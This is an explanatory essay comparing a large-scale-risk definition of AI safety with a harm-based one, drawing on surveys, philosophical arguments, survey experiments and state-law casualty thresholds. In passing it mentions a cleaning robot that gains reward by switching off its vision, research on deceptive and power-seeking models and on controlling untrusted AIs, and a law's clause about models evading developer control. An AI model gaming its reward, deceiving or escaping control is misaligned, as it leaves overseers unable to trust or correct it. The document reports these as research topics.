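# Defining safe AI development: large-scale misuse and accident risk, or harm in general

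## What the two kinds of definition say

AI safety is the effort, in research and policy, to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm, but people in the field disagree about which harms the term covers. Some limit it to very large harms, such as a model helping a terrorist make a biological weapon. Others apply it to every harm an AI system does, including the unfair rejection of a single job application.

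Anyone who wants to count, fund or regulate safety research has to define safe AI development or accept someone else's definition. Two recent definitions represent the main options.

### The IAPS definition and its five choices

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the technical safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. To decide which papers to count, they defined "safe AI development" as the development of systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". This is the main example of a large-scale-risk definition, meaning a definition of safety that covers only large-scale risks from misuse or accident. It contains five separate choices.

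These definitions assess the safety of the AI system itself, not of the organisation using it, such as a hospital that bought it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) instead treats safety as a property of a whole socio-technical system, meaning the machine together with the people, rules and chains of command around it. On that view, nobody can establish that a model is safe by examining the model alone.

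Delaney and colleagues limit their survey to the development stage. They name three kinds of work that this excludes: corrections to systems already in use; technical tools for AI governance, such as measures that make a high-risk model harder to steal; and systemic safety, which deals with the setting in which AI operates, for instance by strengthening defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. They describe all three as potentially valuable.

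"Unlikely" sets a standard of probability that allows some risk. Safety engineers often ask for more. *Unsafe at any AUC* requires a safety claim to cover every foreseen state of the system and its environment. The goal is to eliminate loss, whereas risk management would keep the probability of loss below a tolerable level. A system with a known but very unlikely path to disaster could meet Delaney and colleagues' definition but would fail the engineering standard.

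"Large-scale" probably excludes more research than any other word in the definition, but the definition gives no threshold of death, injury or damage above which a harm counts as large-scale. Finally, the definition covers only two causes of harm, misuse and accident. It has no obvious place for structural risk, which *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* traces to incentives that push even well-intentioned actors towards harm.

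Delaney and colleagues also explain their definition in looser terms, as ensuring that systems behave as intended and cause no unintended harm, even as they become more capable and autonomous. This explanation omits the restriction to large-scale harm. It also excludes misuse, since a person who misuses a system intends the harm. Someone who uses the explanation in place of the definition will end up with a different set of papers.

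### The harm-based definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". This definition is harm-based, so harm of any size from AI counts. Under it, the answers to the same five questions are as follows.

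| Choice | IAPS definition | Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Object of judgement | AI systems | Research projects, by their aim |
| Stage | Development | Development and deployment |
| Likelihood | Large-scale risk must be unlikely | No level; the aim must be to prevent or reduce harm |
| Size of harm | Large-scale | Any |
| Causes | Misuse or accident | Any, if the harm comes from an AI system's development or deployment |

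The IAPS definition describes a way of building a product, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini's describes a field of research. The IAPS definition therefore needs a further step before anyone can apply it to a paper. Delaney and colleagues took that step by looking for technical research that "could be used" to develop systems of the right kind. A paper can pass that test whatever its writer hoped to achieve, whereas under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, whether it counts depends on its aim.

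The two definitions also use "development" differently. For IAPS, it is the stage at which safety work happens. In the harm-based definition, it is one of the stages at which harm arises, so safety covers the energy used to train a model and the treatment of the workers who label its data.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the complaint that such a wide definition excludes nothing. They reply that it excludes work on whether those who hold power through AI hold it legitimately, and work that values transparency for its own sake. It also excludes work whose main goal is justice for people a system has already harmed, and work on using AI to help people flourish, such as new forms of political representation. They argue that the definition explains what unites the field and would lead to less harm.

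### Misuse, accident, alignment and AI ethics

Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" program to break into a website. They call this "abuse" and distinguish it from security, which concerns attacks on the AI system itself.

Accident risk is the risk that a system does harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. In March 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Sources differ on whether accidents include misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates them. Delaney and colleagues name only two causes of harm, misuse and accident, but they include research on power-seeking and deceptive models,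 so misalignment has to fall under accident in their definition.

Alignment generally means making an AI system act as its developer intends. Amodei and colleagues use an office cleaning robot to show why this is difficult. If the robot earns its reward whenever it sees no mess, it may switch off its vision and get a perfect score while the office stays dirty.

AI ethics research deals with harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. A standard example is a health-care algorithm, already in use, that referred too few Black patients. Much of this work comes from a community separate from AI safety research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They write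 that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

Delaney and colleagues call safe AI development "related to, but broader than" alignment. Misuse is the main reason it is broader, since a model that answers questions helpfully, exactly as its developer intended, can help someone make a weapon. Two of their research categories illustrate the difference. Unlearning deliberately makes a model worse at certain dangerous tasks, whatever its goals, and research on controlling untrusted AIs tries to make a model less dangerous even if it is misaligned.

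Safety engineers give another reason to keep the two ideas apart. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that a system can fully meet a well-meant specification and still be hazardous, because the specification may have missed something. Developers who equate safety with alignment can declare a system safe merely because it does what they asked.

### How the wording changed

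In 2016, Amodei and colleagues focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They noted that people often called reducing this risk "AI safety" in public discussions. They set no minimum size for an accident, and wrote that small accidents were a very concrete threat, while the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge. Near the end of the paper, they listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems that other researchers were working on.

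This wording ties safety to the designer's intent, and Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, tested it against real failures. In the Tempe crash, the car's software did not identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. But Uber was testing an unfinished product on public roads, and everyone involved could expect it to fail sometimes. Uber's managers could review how attentively its operators watched the road, but they rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture". A definition limited to gaps between design and behaviour covers the software error but not the managers' failure to supervise the operators.

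Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, focused on "existential safety", the prevention of human extinction, which they explicitly distinguished from the safety of present-day systems. They chose extinction over global catastrophe in general because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees it is bad. They observed that fairness, accountability and transparency were "not often considered AI safety problems", since many such problems pose no immediate and direct danger to people's bodies or property. They added that these could become matters of existential safety as AI grew more powerful.

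Others did not keep the two terms apart. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI safety as a field about the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, but takes its five main topics from the 2016 paper, which had deliberately played down such scenarios. Around the same time, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a research agenda that gave safety a wider scope than the 2016 paper had, including monitoring and systemic effects, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out.

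Misuse was added to definitions later, and only to some of them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a Wikipedia entry that lists "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences", but also a definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, that mentions only unintended behaviour. The IAPS definition of 2024 gives misuse and accidents equal weight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise pairs misuse with malfunctions. It also covers much that happens after development, with research areas for controlling deployed systems and for helping society withstand the incidents that still occur.

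### Professing one definition and applying another

A written definition may not be the one that people use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they apply, and its operative concept, which actually determines how they sort particular cases. They suggest that many safety researchers would accept the harm-based definition if asked about it but still treat work on bias or privacy as marginal.

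Harding and Kirk-Giannini use quotations as their evidence. The Wikipedia entry that opens with accidents, misuse or other harmful consequences goes on to say that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. Hendrycks and colleagues define their research as making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Both passages pair a wide definition with a narrow emphasis. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini hand-picked the quotations, and their claim that researchers would endorse the wide definition if asked is a guess, since they did not ask any.

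In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) describe a different kind of mismatch. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Their definition of safety was narrow, centred on highly capable systems and on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Of the 2,182 papers that met this definition, only 28 had control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk as their main topic. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its faults) or alignment training. They conclude that the catastrophic risks used to make the field's public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

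That conclusion is too strong. Delaney and colleagues count interpretability as work against large-scale risks because it may reveal what a model believes and how it reasons, and a writer may have a catastrophe in mind without mentioning it in the abstract. The figure of 28 is better read as evidence that surveying the field by topic will give a very different picture from surveying it by motive.

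### Who needs a definition, and for what

Someone surveying research papers needs a definition that different readers would apply in the same way to thousands of titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro call the definitions the main design decision of their study, because the models that classified the papers did not learn from the data what counts as safety.

Funders want to know where money is lacking. Delaney and colleagues wrote partly for them, and warn that funders who ignore what companies are likely to do may pay for the same work twice. A definition that is too wide can also mislead funders, because a neglected problem is easy to miss when the rest of the field is active, while one that is too narrow can keep useful projects from being considered.

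An institute's definition sets its remit, including whom it hires, which outside experts it invites and which requests it turns down. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI", which limits the kind of system but not the size of the harm.

Legislators need the most precise definition, because a company must be able to tell in advance whether a duty applies to it, and a court must be able to check afterwards. Neither "large-scale" nor "harm" is precise enough for that unless the law specifies it further.

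### A chatbot that gives biased hiring advice

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot to rank job applicants, and the chatbot marks down people whose names suggest they are Black. A researcher proposes to measure the bias and train it out of the model. Under the harm-based definition, this work is safety research because it aims to reduce a harm from an AI system.

The IAPS definition, by contrast, excludes the project, but only because a lost interview is not a large-scale harm. The project otherwise fits the definition. It concerns an AI system and is part of development, and the bias can count as an accident because nobody intended it. The exclusion is uncertain, though, because one chatbot may advise thousands of employers, and the definition doesn't specify whether many small harms add up to a large one.

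Under Silva and Oduro's sorting rules, a paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it studies bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models, for example through red-teaming or a benchmark for harmlessness. A researcher could therefore move the same project from ethics to safety by presenting it differently.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets out which capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Silva and Oduro report that most such frameworks have no trigger for discriminatory harm, in employment or elsewhere. The chip-maker NVIDIA is one of two exceptions. Under its framework, cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" go to an independent ethics committee.

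## The arguments for counting all harms and for counting only large-scale risks

Whether the biased hiring chatbot belongs to AI safety depends on how AI safety is defined. People choose a definition for a purpose, so the first decision is what the definition is for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who make the fullest argument for the harm-based definition, start from the purposes a definition should serve. The case for a large-scale-risk definition is more scattered, and most of the writers who contribute to it were arguing about something else.

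### Two purposes for a definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat the question as one of conceptual engineering, the branch of philosophy concerned with which concepts people should use, regardless of which they use now. They hold that a concept of AI safety should serve two purposes, explaining why the field's central research programmes belong together and helping to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

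On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that a definition doesn't harm anyone directly, but argue that it has an indirect effect. The boundaries of a field influence what its members read, who works with whom, and whom governments consult as experts. If research would reduce harm, but funders and ministers pass over it because it doesn't count as safety, the definition leads to more harm.

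"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" compares the harm-based definition with two rivals. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic risks from future AI systems. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and includes only work that uses engineering methods. The paper argues that the harm-based definition serves both purposes better than either rival, and better than any other boundary, narrower or wider.

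The IAPS definition differs from both rivals. Like the Catastrophic Conception, it covers only large harms, but it does not mention future systems. A model on sale today that gave real help to a bioterrorist would already fail to meet it. Several objections to the Catastrophic Conception depend on the word "future", so objections to that conception need to be checked again before anyone uses them against the IAPS definition.

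### What holds the field together

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that AI safety is one field because its researchers all aim to prevent harm from AI, even when their work seems to have little in common. For example, a philosopher may ask whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, while an engineer builds a detector for unusual inputs. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception cannot explain this unity, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Work on adversarial inputs, training with human preferences and interpretability applies to small risks as readily as to large ones. They conclude that a definition restricted to future catastrophes would arbitrarily exclude much of this research.

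This conclusion does not hold for the IAPS definition as Delaney and colleagues applied it. They counted methods that work on harms of every size, because those methods also work on large ones. Human feedback, interpretability and robustness made up three quarters of the 80 papers they found, and these are the topics that Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect a catastrophe-based definition to exclude. The IAPS definition does exclude work that bears only on smaller harms, such as the hiring project.

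Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that catastrophic harms are continuous with lesser ones. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that both were in their training text. Many catastrophic risks are likewise larger versions of familiar ones. Researchers on misinformation already study how AI can damage democratic processes, and in one catastrophic scenario that damage goes so far that people permanently lose political power. Anyone who separates the catastrophic cases from the rest will miss part of the explanation for both.

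Hate speech and bomb-making instructions do both originate in training data, and filtering that data can help with both, but the two problems may still need different remedies. A model can probably lose its knowledge of how to make a nerve agent with little effect on ordinary users, whereas a model that couldn't recognise hate speech would be no use to a moderator trying to remove it. The tolerable rate of failure also differs. A filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 hateful messages prevents most of the harm, but one that stops 999 of every 1,000 requests for help with a weapon may achieve very little if the remaining request yields a working weapon. People who work on the two problems therefore have good reason to read each other's work, though some also have good reason to specialise.

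Continuity may also not extend to every large risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise the Engineering Conception by saying that harms from autonomous, agentic AI have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. These harms may not have a close analogue in research on bias or privacy either.

Even if small and large harms were completely continuous, it would still be possible to draw a boundary between them. Speed is continuous too, and speed limits are useful even though nothing special happens at exactly 30 miles an hour. But any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, so whoever picks one has to defend it.

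### Three ways of organising researchers

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three versions of the AI safety community. In the Safe Scenario, researchers rank projects by how much each can be expected to reduce harm from AI, and governments consult people according to how much they know about reducing it. The Catastrophic Scenario is the same, except that only catastrophic harms from future systems count. In the Engineering Scenario, any harm counts, but only engineering projects get priority and only engineers advise governments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safe Scenario would reduce harm most, because the other two exclude some useful projects and knowledgeable people regardless of their merits.

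Put this way, the conclusion follows almost from logic alone, because someone who ranks projects perfectly can never do worse with a longer list. The comparison presents the result as an effect of the definition, but the result depends on the assumption that projects in the Safe Scenario are ranked soundly by merit. Real committees rank imperfectly, and they do worst when comparing unlike things, such as a thousand unfair job rejections and a slightly lower chance of an engineered pandemic. A longer list could help them by bringing in an excellent project that nobody had considered, or hurt them by shifting money towards whatever is easiest to measure.

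Ranking by merit is also a way to set priorities, which the definition of a field doesn't have to do. Medicine covers both acne and cancer, and health ministries don't use the definition of medicine to divide their budgets. A foundation could keep the large-scale-risk definition of "AI safety", run a second programme on AI ethics, and compare the best proposals from both. Delaney and colleagues also separate defining the field from choosing what to fund. They warn that their survey cannot identify good funding opportunities on its own. A funder should also ask how promising an approach is, whether it has other benefits, whether it might do harm, and which institution is well placed to support it.

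The remaining argument is an empirical claim that work loses money and influence because it isn't called safety work. This is plausible, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini assert it without measuring it. The effect must also depend on who adopts the definition. A ministry that defines safety narrowly may stop inviting discrimination experts to its meetings, while a narrow definition in the methods section of a literature survey probably doesn't affect anyone's budget.

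### Gatekeeping and safety-washing

Harding and Kirk-Giannini have two further worries about the Catastrophic Conception. The first is gatekeeping. Technical work is much easier to do and to assess when the systems it studies already exist. But if safety concerns only future systems, an experiment on a present model counts as safety research only if its lessons will carry over to them. Those who count it must assume, for instance, that a method for overseeing a text-only model will also work on other kinds of model. Two teams could run similar experiments, and only the team that explained the relevance to future systems would qualify. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that team to consist of people who already accept the catastrophic view.

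The IAPS definition avoids most of this problem because it requires no assumption about future systems. Some of it remains because a reader who judges papers by title and abstract will notice a connection to large-scale risk more easily when the writer points it out. But the harm-based definition also sets a condition for inclusion, which is that the research aims to prevent harm. It can therefore include one of two identical experiments and exclude the other because only the first team had that aim.

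The second worry is safety-washing, in which a company talks about safety while resisting effective regulation. This is easy if "safety" refers only to catastrophes from systems that do not exist yet. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) raise a related suspicion in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which responds to a public statement signed by AI researchers and industry leaders. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that the executives who signed it are the people best placed to gain power and wealth from AI, and that the rules these executives propose for future rogue systems would entrench their own position. Both claims could be true even if the risk of extinction is real.

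A company that accepted the IAPS definition could not put off all work on safety, although it could ignore bias and still call itself safe. Under a wide definition, a developer could instead make its chatbot less offensive, report this as progress on safety, and leave its dangerous capabilities unexamined. Delaney and colleagues note that training on human feedback prevents embarrassing answers and makes a product more useful, so companies have commercial reasons to do it anyway. Under either definition, outsiders have to check what a company has done.

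### Would work on catastrophes lose priority?

Counting all harms would make research on catastrophic risk compete with research on every other harm, and some readers will fear that it would suffer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. They argue that a community that ranks research by merit would still put it first if it were the best way to reduce harm. They suspect that it is not the best way, in which case they think the world would be safer if the effort went elsewhere.

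The reply assumes that the community can tell which work has merit, so it works in the idealised scenario but is much weaker outside it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own remark about present systems counts against them. If work on existing systems is easier to assess, a committee that sincerely tries to rank by merit will still tend to favour it, because the evidence for it is better and somebody who helps to prevent a disaster that has never happened has few successes to show.

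Reserving money for catastrophic risk would be a crude correction for this bias. One way to do so is to define AI safety as work on large-scale risks. Another is to define the field broadly and reserve part of its budget for catastrophic risk, which would keep most of what Harding and Kirk-Giannini want. They give no estimate to support their suspicion about merit, so it does little to resolve the disagreement. A reader who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely can accept every step of their reply and still expect catastrophic risk to rank first.

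### Losses that nobody can correct

The main reason to single out large-scale risks is that people may be unable to recover from such a failure. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, defends the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court accepts freeing some guilty people to avoid convicting an innocent one. The burden of proof in each case depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

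Price applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the contractor Thiokol had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100. A disaster that threatened the human species would endanger some eight billion lives, so Price places a very heavy burden of proof on people who want to set the concern aside. He adds that nobody can rely on trial and error to learn about novel risks.

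A common objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a large enough disaster. Price grants that this is reasonable in general and says that any practical answer has to rely on experts. He does not think the objection applies to AI, because the probabilities of disaster given by experts are far from tiny.

All this is a good argument for taking large-scale risks seriously, but not for removing smaller harms from the field. Price does not want to remove them. He recommends a community that includes people working on short-term and long-term risks, partly because regulators have to deal with both and because decisions made now may limit what is possible later. His principle supports giving catastrophic risk a secure place in the field, which either definition could do.

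Lazar, Howard and Narayanan answer that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They thought most signatories of the 2023 statement themselves believed that runaway AI was some way off and would depend on a significant scientific advance. They wrote that existing systems were already doing concentrated harm, and asked why anyone should trust society to handle future risks if it won't do the hard work on present ones. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) likewise puts more urgent harms first because research resources are limited, and mentions evidence that progress had recently slowed. These arguments depend on how far away the danger is, so they need rechecking whenever AI systems improve.

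These arguments are also weaker against the IAPS definition than against the statement on extinction. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan say that a "rogue human" with AI assistance will become dangerous well before a rogue AI does. The IAPS definition includes misuse, so it already covers harm caused by such a person if the harm is large enough.

*Unsafe at any AUC* draws a different lesson from the Challenger disaster. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the danger from the seals, and the organisation had gradually come to treat it as normal. On this view, it is a mistake to ask about risk "from AI", or from hypothetical inventions, as if the technology were a disaster in itself, apart from the people and incentives around it. But this dispute is more about the causes of harm than its size. *Unsafe at any AUC* also studies Chernobyl and Bhopal, and someone could accept its whole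 account of these accidents while still reserving the word "safety" for losses on that scale.

### Neglect by firms and markets

A second argument for the narrow definition is about incentives. A company may lose a customer if its chatbot insults them, but if its model helped to cause a pandemic, the company would bear only a small part of the harm. Governments and charities might therefore concentrate on large-scale risks and leave smaller harms to commercial pressure.

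Delaney and colleagues examined three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation and making products more useful. They identified three approaches with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives. The first is the study of model organisms of misalignment, simple models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, to test remedies for it. The second is multi-agent safety, which deals with interactions between AI systems. The third is safety by design, which includes attempts to prove formally that a system will behave in certain ways. Together these approaches accounted for three of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues think progress on them may be slow without outside money or effort.

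This is useful evidence of neglect within the large-scale category, but it cannot show that large-scale risks are more neglected than bias or loss of privacy, because the survey left those harms out. Neglect was also very uneven within the category, with nearly two fifths of the papers on human feedback alone, so a funder looking for neglected work would learn more from the list of approaches than from the definition.

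Critics also doubt that companies adequately address present harms. In 2023 Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. They wrote that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The British government had meanwhile put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models. The reported cuts come from a single year, but they suggest that companies will not reliably address smaller harms. Companies have the least commercial reason to prevent a harm when the victim is not the customer. The employer pays for the hiring chatbot, for example, and an applicant it marks down may never learn that it was involved.

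### Specialised expertise

Work on large-scale risks may also require people with particular training. Evaluating whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists and security specialists, while studying hiring bias requires employment lawyers and social scientists. A field with a narrow subject can develop common methods and train newcomers quickly.

In *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding (2024) call the AI safety community remarkably well organised. They report a talk by Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied the community. She described online forums where members record the community's knowledge at impressive speed, career advice, forecasting platforms, research by companies and non-profit groups, and prize competitions. Ahmed suggested that this community-building could serve as a model for researchers on fairness and accountability.

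The same closeness can shut outsiders out of conversations about safety, a risk Valenzuela and Harding see in a fairly homogeneous community. They also report a formal argument for including outsiders. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered a person who cares about several independent things, can measure only some of them, and has a machine pursue a goal built from those. They showed that, under mild assumptions, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad by her full set of values, because the machine sacrifices the things she left out to get more of the things she included.

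Hadfield-Menell then applied the result to a case where each of those things matters to a different person. Anyone whose concern is missing from the machine's goal ends up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits. He took this as a technical safety reason to widen participation in AI development. Some audience members questioned whether the result holds in real systems, where the things people care about are not always independent.

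The result concerns a machine that pursues one goal without limit, so applying it to definitions of safe AI development requires a further step. A research field does not behave like such a machine. People who study pandemics do not normally make discrimination worse by doing so. The analogy is closer when pandemic and discrimination researchers share a fixed budget, because more money for one group then leaves less for the other.

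Two projects at the same workshop tested what happens when outsiders take part in safety work. In the first, researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with people from four marginalised groups in the United States and turned the discussions into rules for a language model. These rules differed in important ways from those that developers had written. In the second, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The two performed equally well, and the model trained on the public's principles showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Outsiders can evidently change the content of safety work without making the model less capable. Both projects took place inside AI companies, though, so companies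 can involve more people without first adopting a broader definition of safety.

Lazar and Nelson go further, saying that the prevailing technical agenda is inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the institutions around it, can limit current and potential dangers. If they are right, a purely technical field has the wrong expertise even for catastrophes. That is a strong objection to the IAPS survey covering only technical research, but a weaker objection to its focus on large-scale risks, because a sociologist who studies how commercial deadlines lead a company to skip tests for dangerous capabilities is also working on a large-scale risk.

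### A term that still excludes something

A label is useful partly because of what it excludes. If "AI safety" covers every harm from AI, including the effect of chatbots on lonely teenagers, a funder who announces a programme on it tells applicants very little about what work is eligible.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer this complaint with specific exclusions, and they also give a general rule. In their view, safety research takes for granted that a certain outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure whether it has occurred. Work that questions either assumption often falls outside the field. An engineer who uses a fairness statistic to reduce bias is therefore doing safety research, but a philosopher who asks whether any statistic could capture fairness may not be. The rule does exclude some work, but it is of limited help to a funder, because most applicants to an AI programme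 could truthfully say that they hope to reduce some harm.

Some people who work on present harms are wary of the wide definition for a different reason. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, called for attention to the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, observed that many people applauded her mention of current harms, but that she still tied policymaking to "safe AI". His title presents safety as a lure. Campaigners against discrimination also want redress for people whom a system has already harmed, and they question who should hold power over AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place both aims outside safety. Campaigners who accept their definition could therefore join the discussion of safety but find these aims treated as off-topic.

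### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics of the existential-risk agenda often say that it draws attention away from harms that are already happening. If so, a definition centred on catastrophe would be bad even for people who never read it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total.

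The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

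The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks, compared with the control group. A negative number would suggest that the headlines distracted people from immediate risks. The figures in brackets are P-values adjusted for multiple tests, and values below 0.05 are conventionally considered significant.

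| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one result suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The result did not replicate in the third study, which had more participants. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

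Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and treats the distraction claim as false. The experiments cannot establish that. They measured what members of the public thought after reading five headlines, and participants could report more worry about everything at once. The critics are mainly concerned with people who have to choose, such as a minister with one free afternoon or a foundation with a fixed budget. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems.

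The experiments weaken one popular argument against the narrow definition, that talk of catastrophe dulls public concern about bias or lost jobs. They do not affect Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument, because it concerns research priorities and the choice of expert advisers. There is also some evidence that extinction is a poor subject for a public campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, whereas concern rises when campaigners talk about more immediate harms such as lost jobs and poor mental health.

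### Which purpose favours which definition

The harm-based definition is better for explaining what AI safety researchers have in common. It covers experiments on current models even if they aren't linked to future disasters, and it fits the 2016 agenda of Amodei and colleagues, which set no minimum size for an accident.

Counting all harms is also the better choice for a body that sets priorities across AI policy or decides which experts to consult, since such a body can do real damage by ignoring a class of harm. It should reserve some money and staff for catastrophic risks so that it doesn't neglect them in favor of harms that are easier to measure.

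A definition limited to large-scale risks suits narrower tasks. Someone who wants to know whether AI companies are doing enough to prevent engineered pandemics learns little from a count of safety papers that includes every paper on offensive language. The narrower definition also suits a specialised team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, provided that somebody else is responsible for the harms the team leaves out. Using the definition for these tasks doesn't require believing that smaller harms matter less.

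Which definition a law should use depends on what the legislators want to prevent. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covered discrimination and bias under "safe and effective systems", and contrasts this with California's bill SB 1047. A legislature worried about hiring software needs the wider definition, while one worried about mass casualties can use the narrower one but will have to specify how many casualties count.

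## How large a harm must be to count

Delaney and colleagues gave no figure for "large-scale", so anyone who applies the IAPS definition has to choose a severity threshold. AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of more than 50 casualties. Published thresholds range from 50 casualties to 800 million deaths, and setting one involves several choices besides the number.

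### Figures in laws, company policies and research

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

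New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, set a higher threshold than California's, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment replaced this with California's definition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also excludes any loss in the value of equity, so a fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion.

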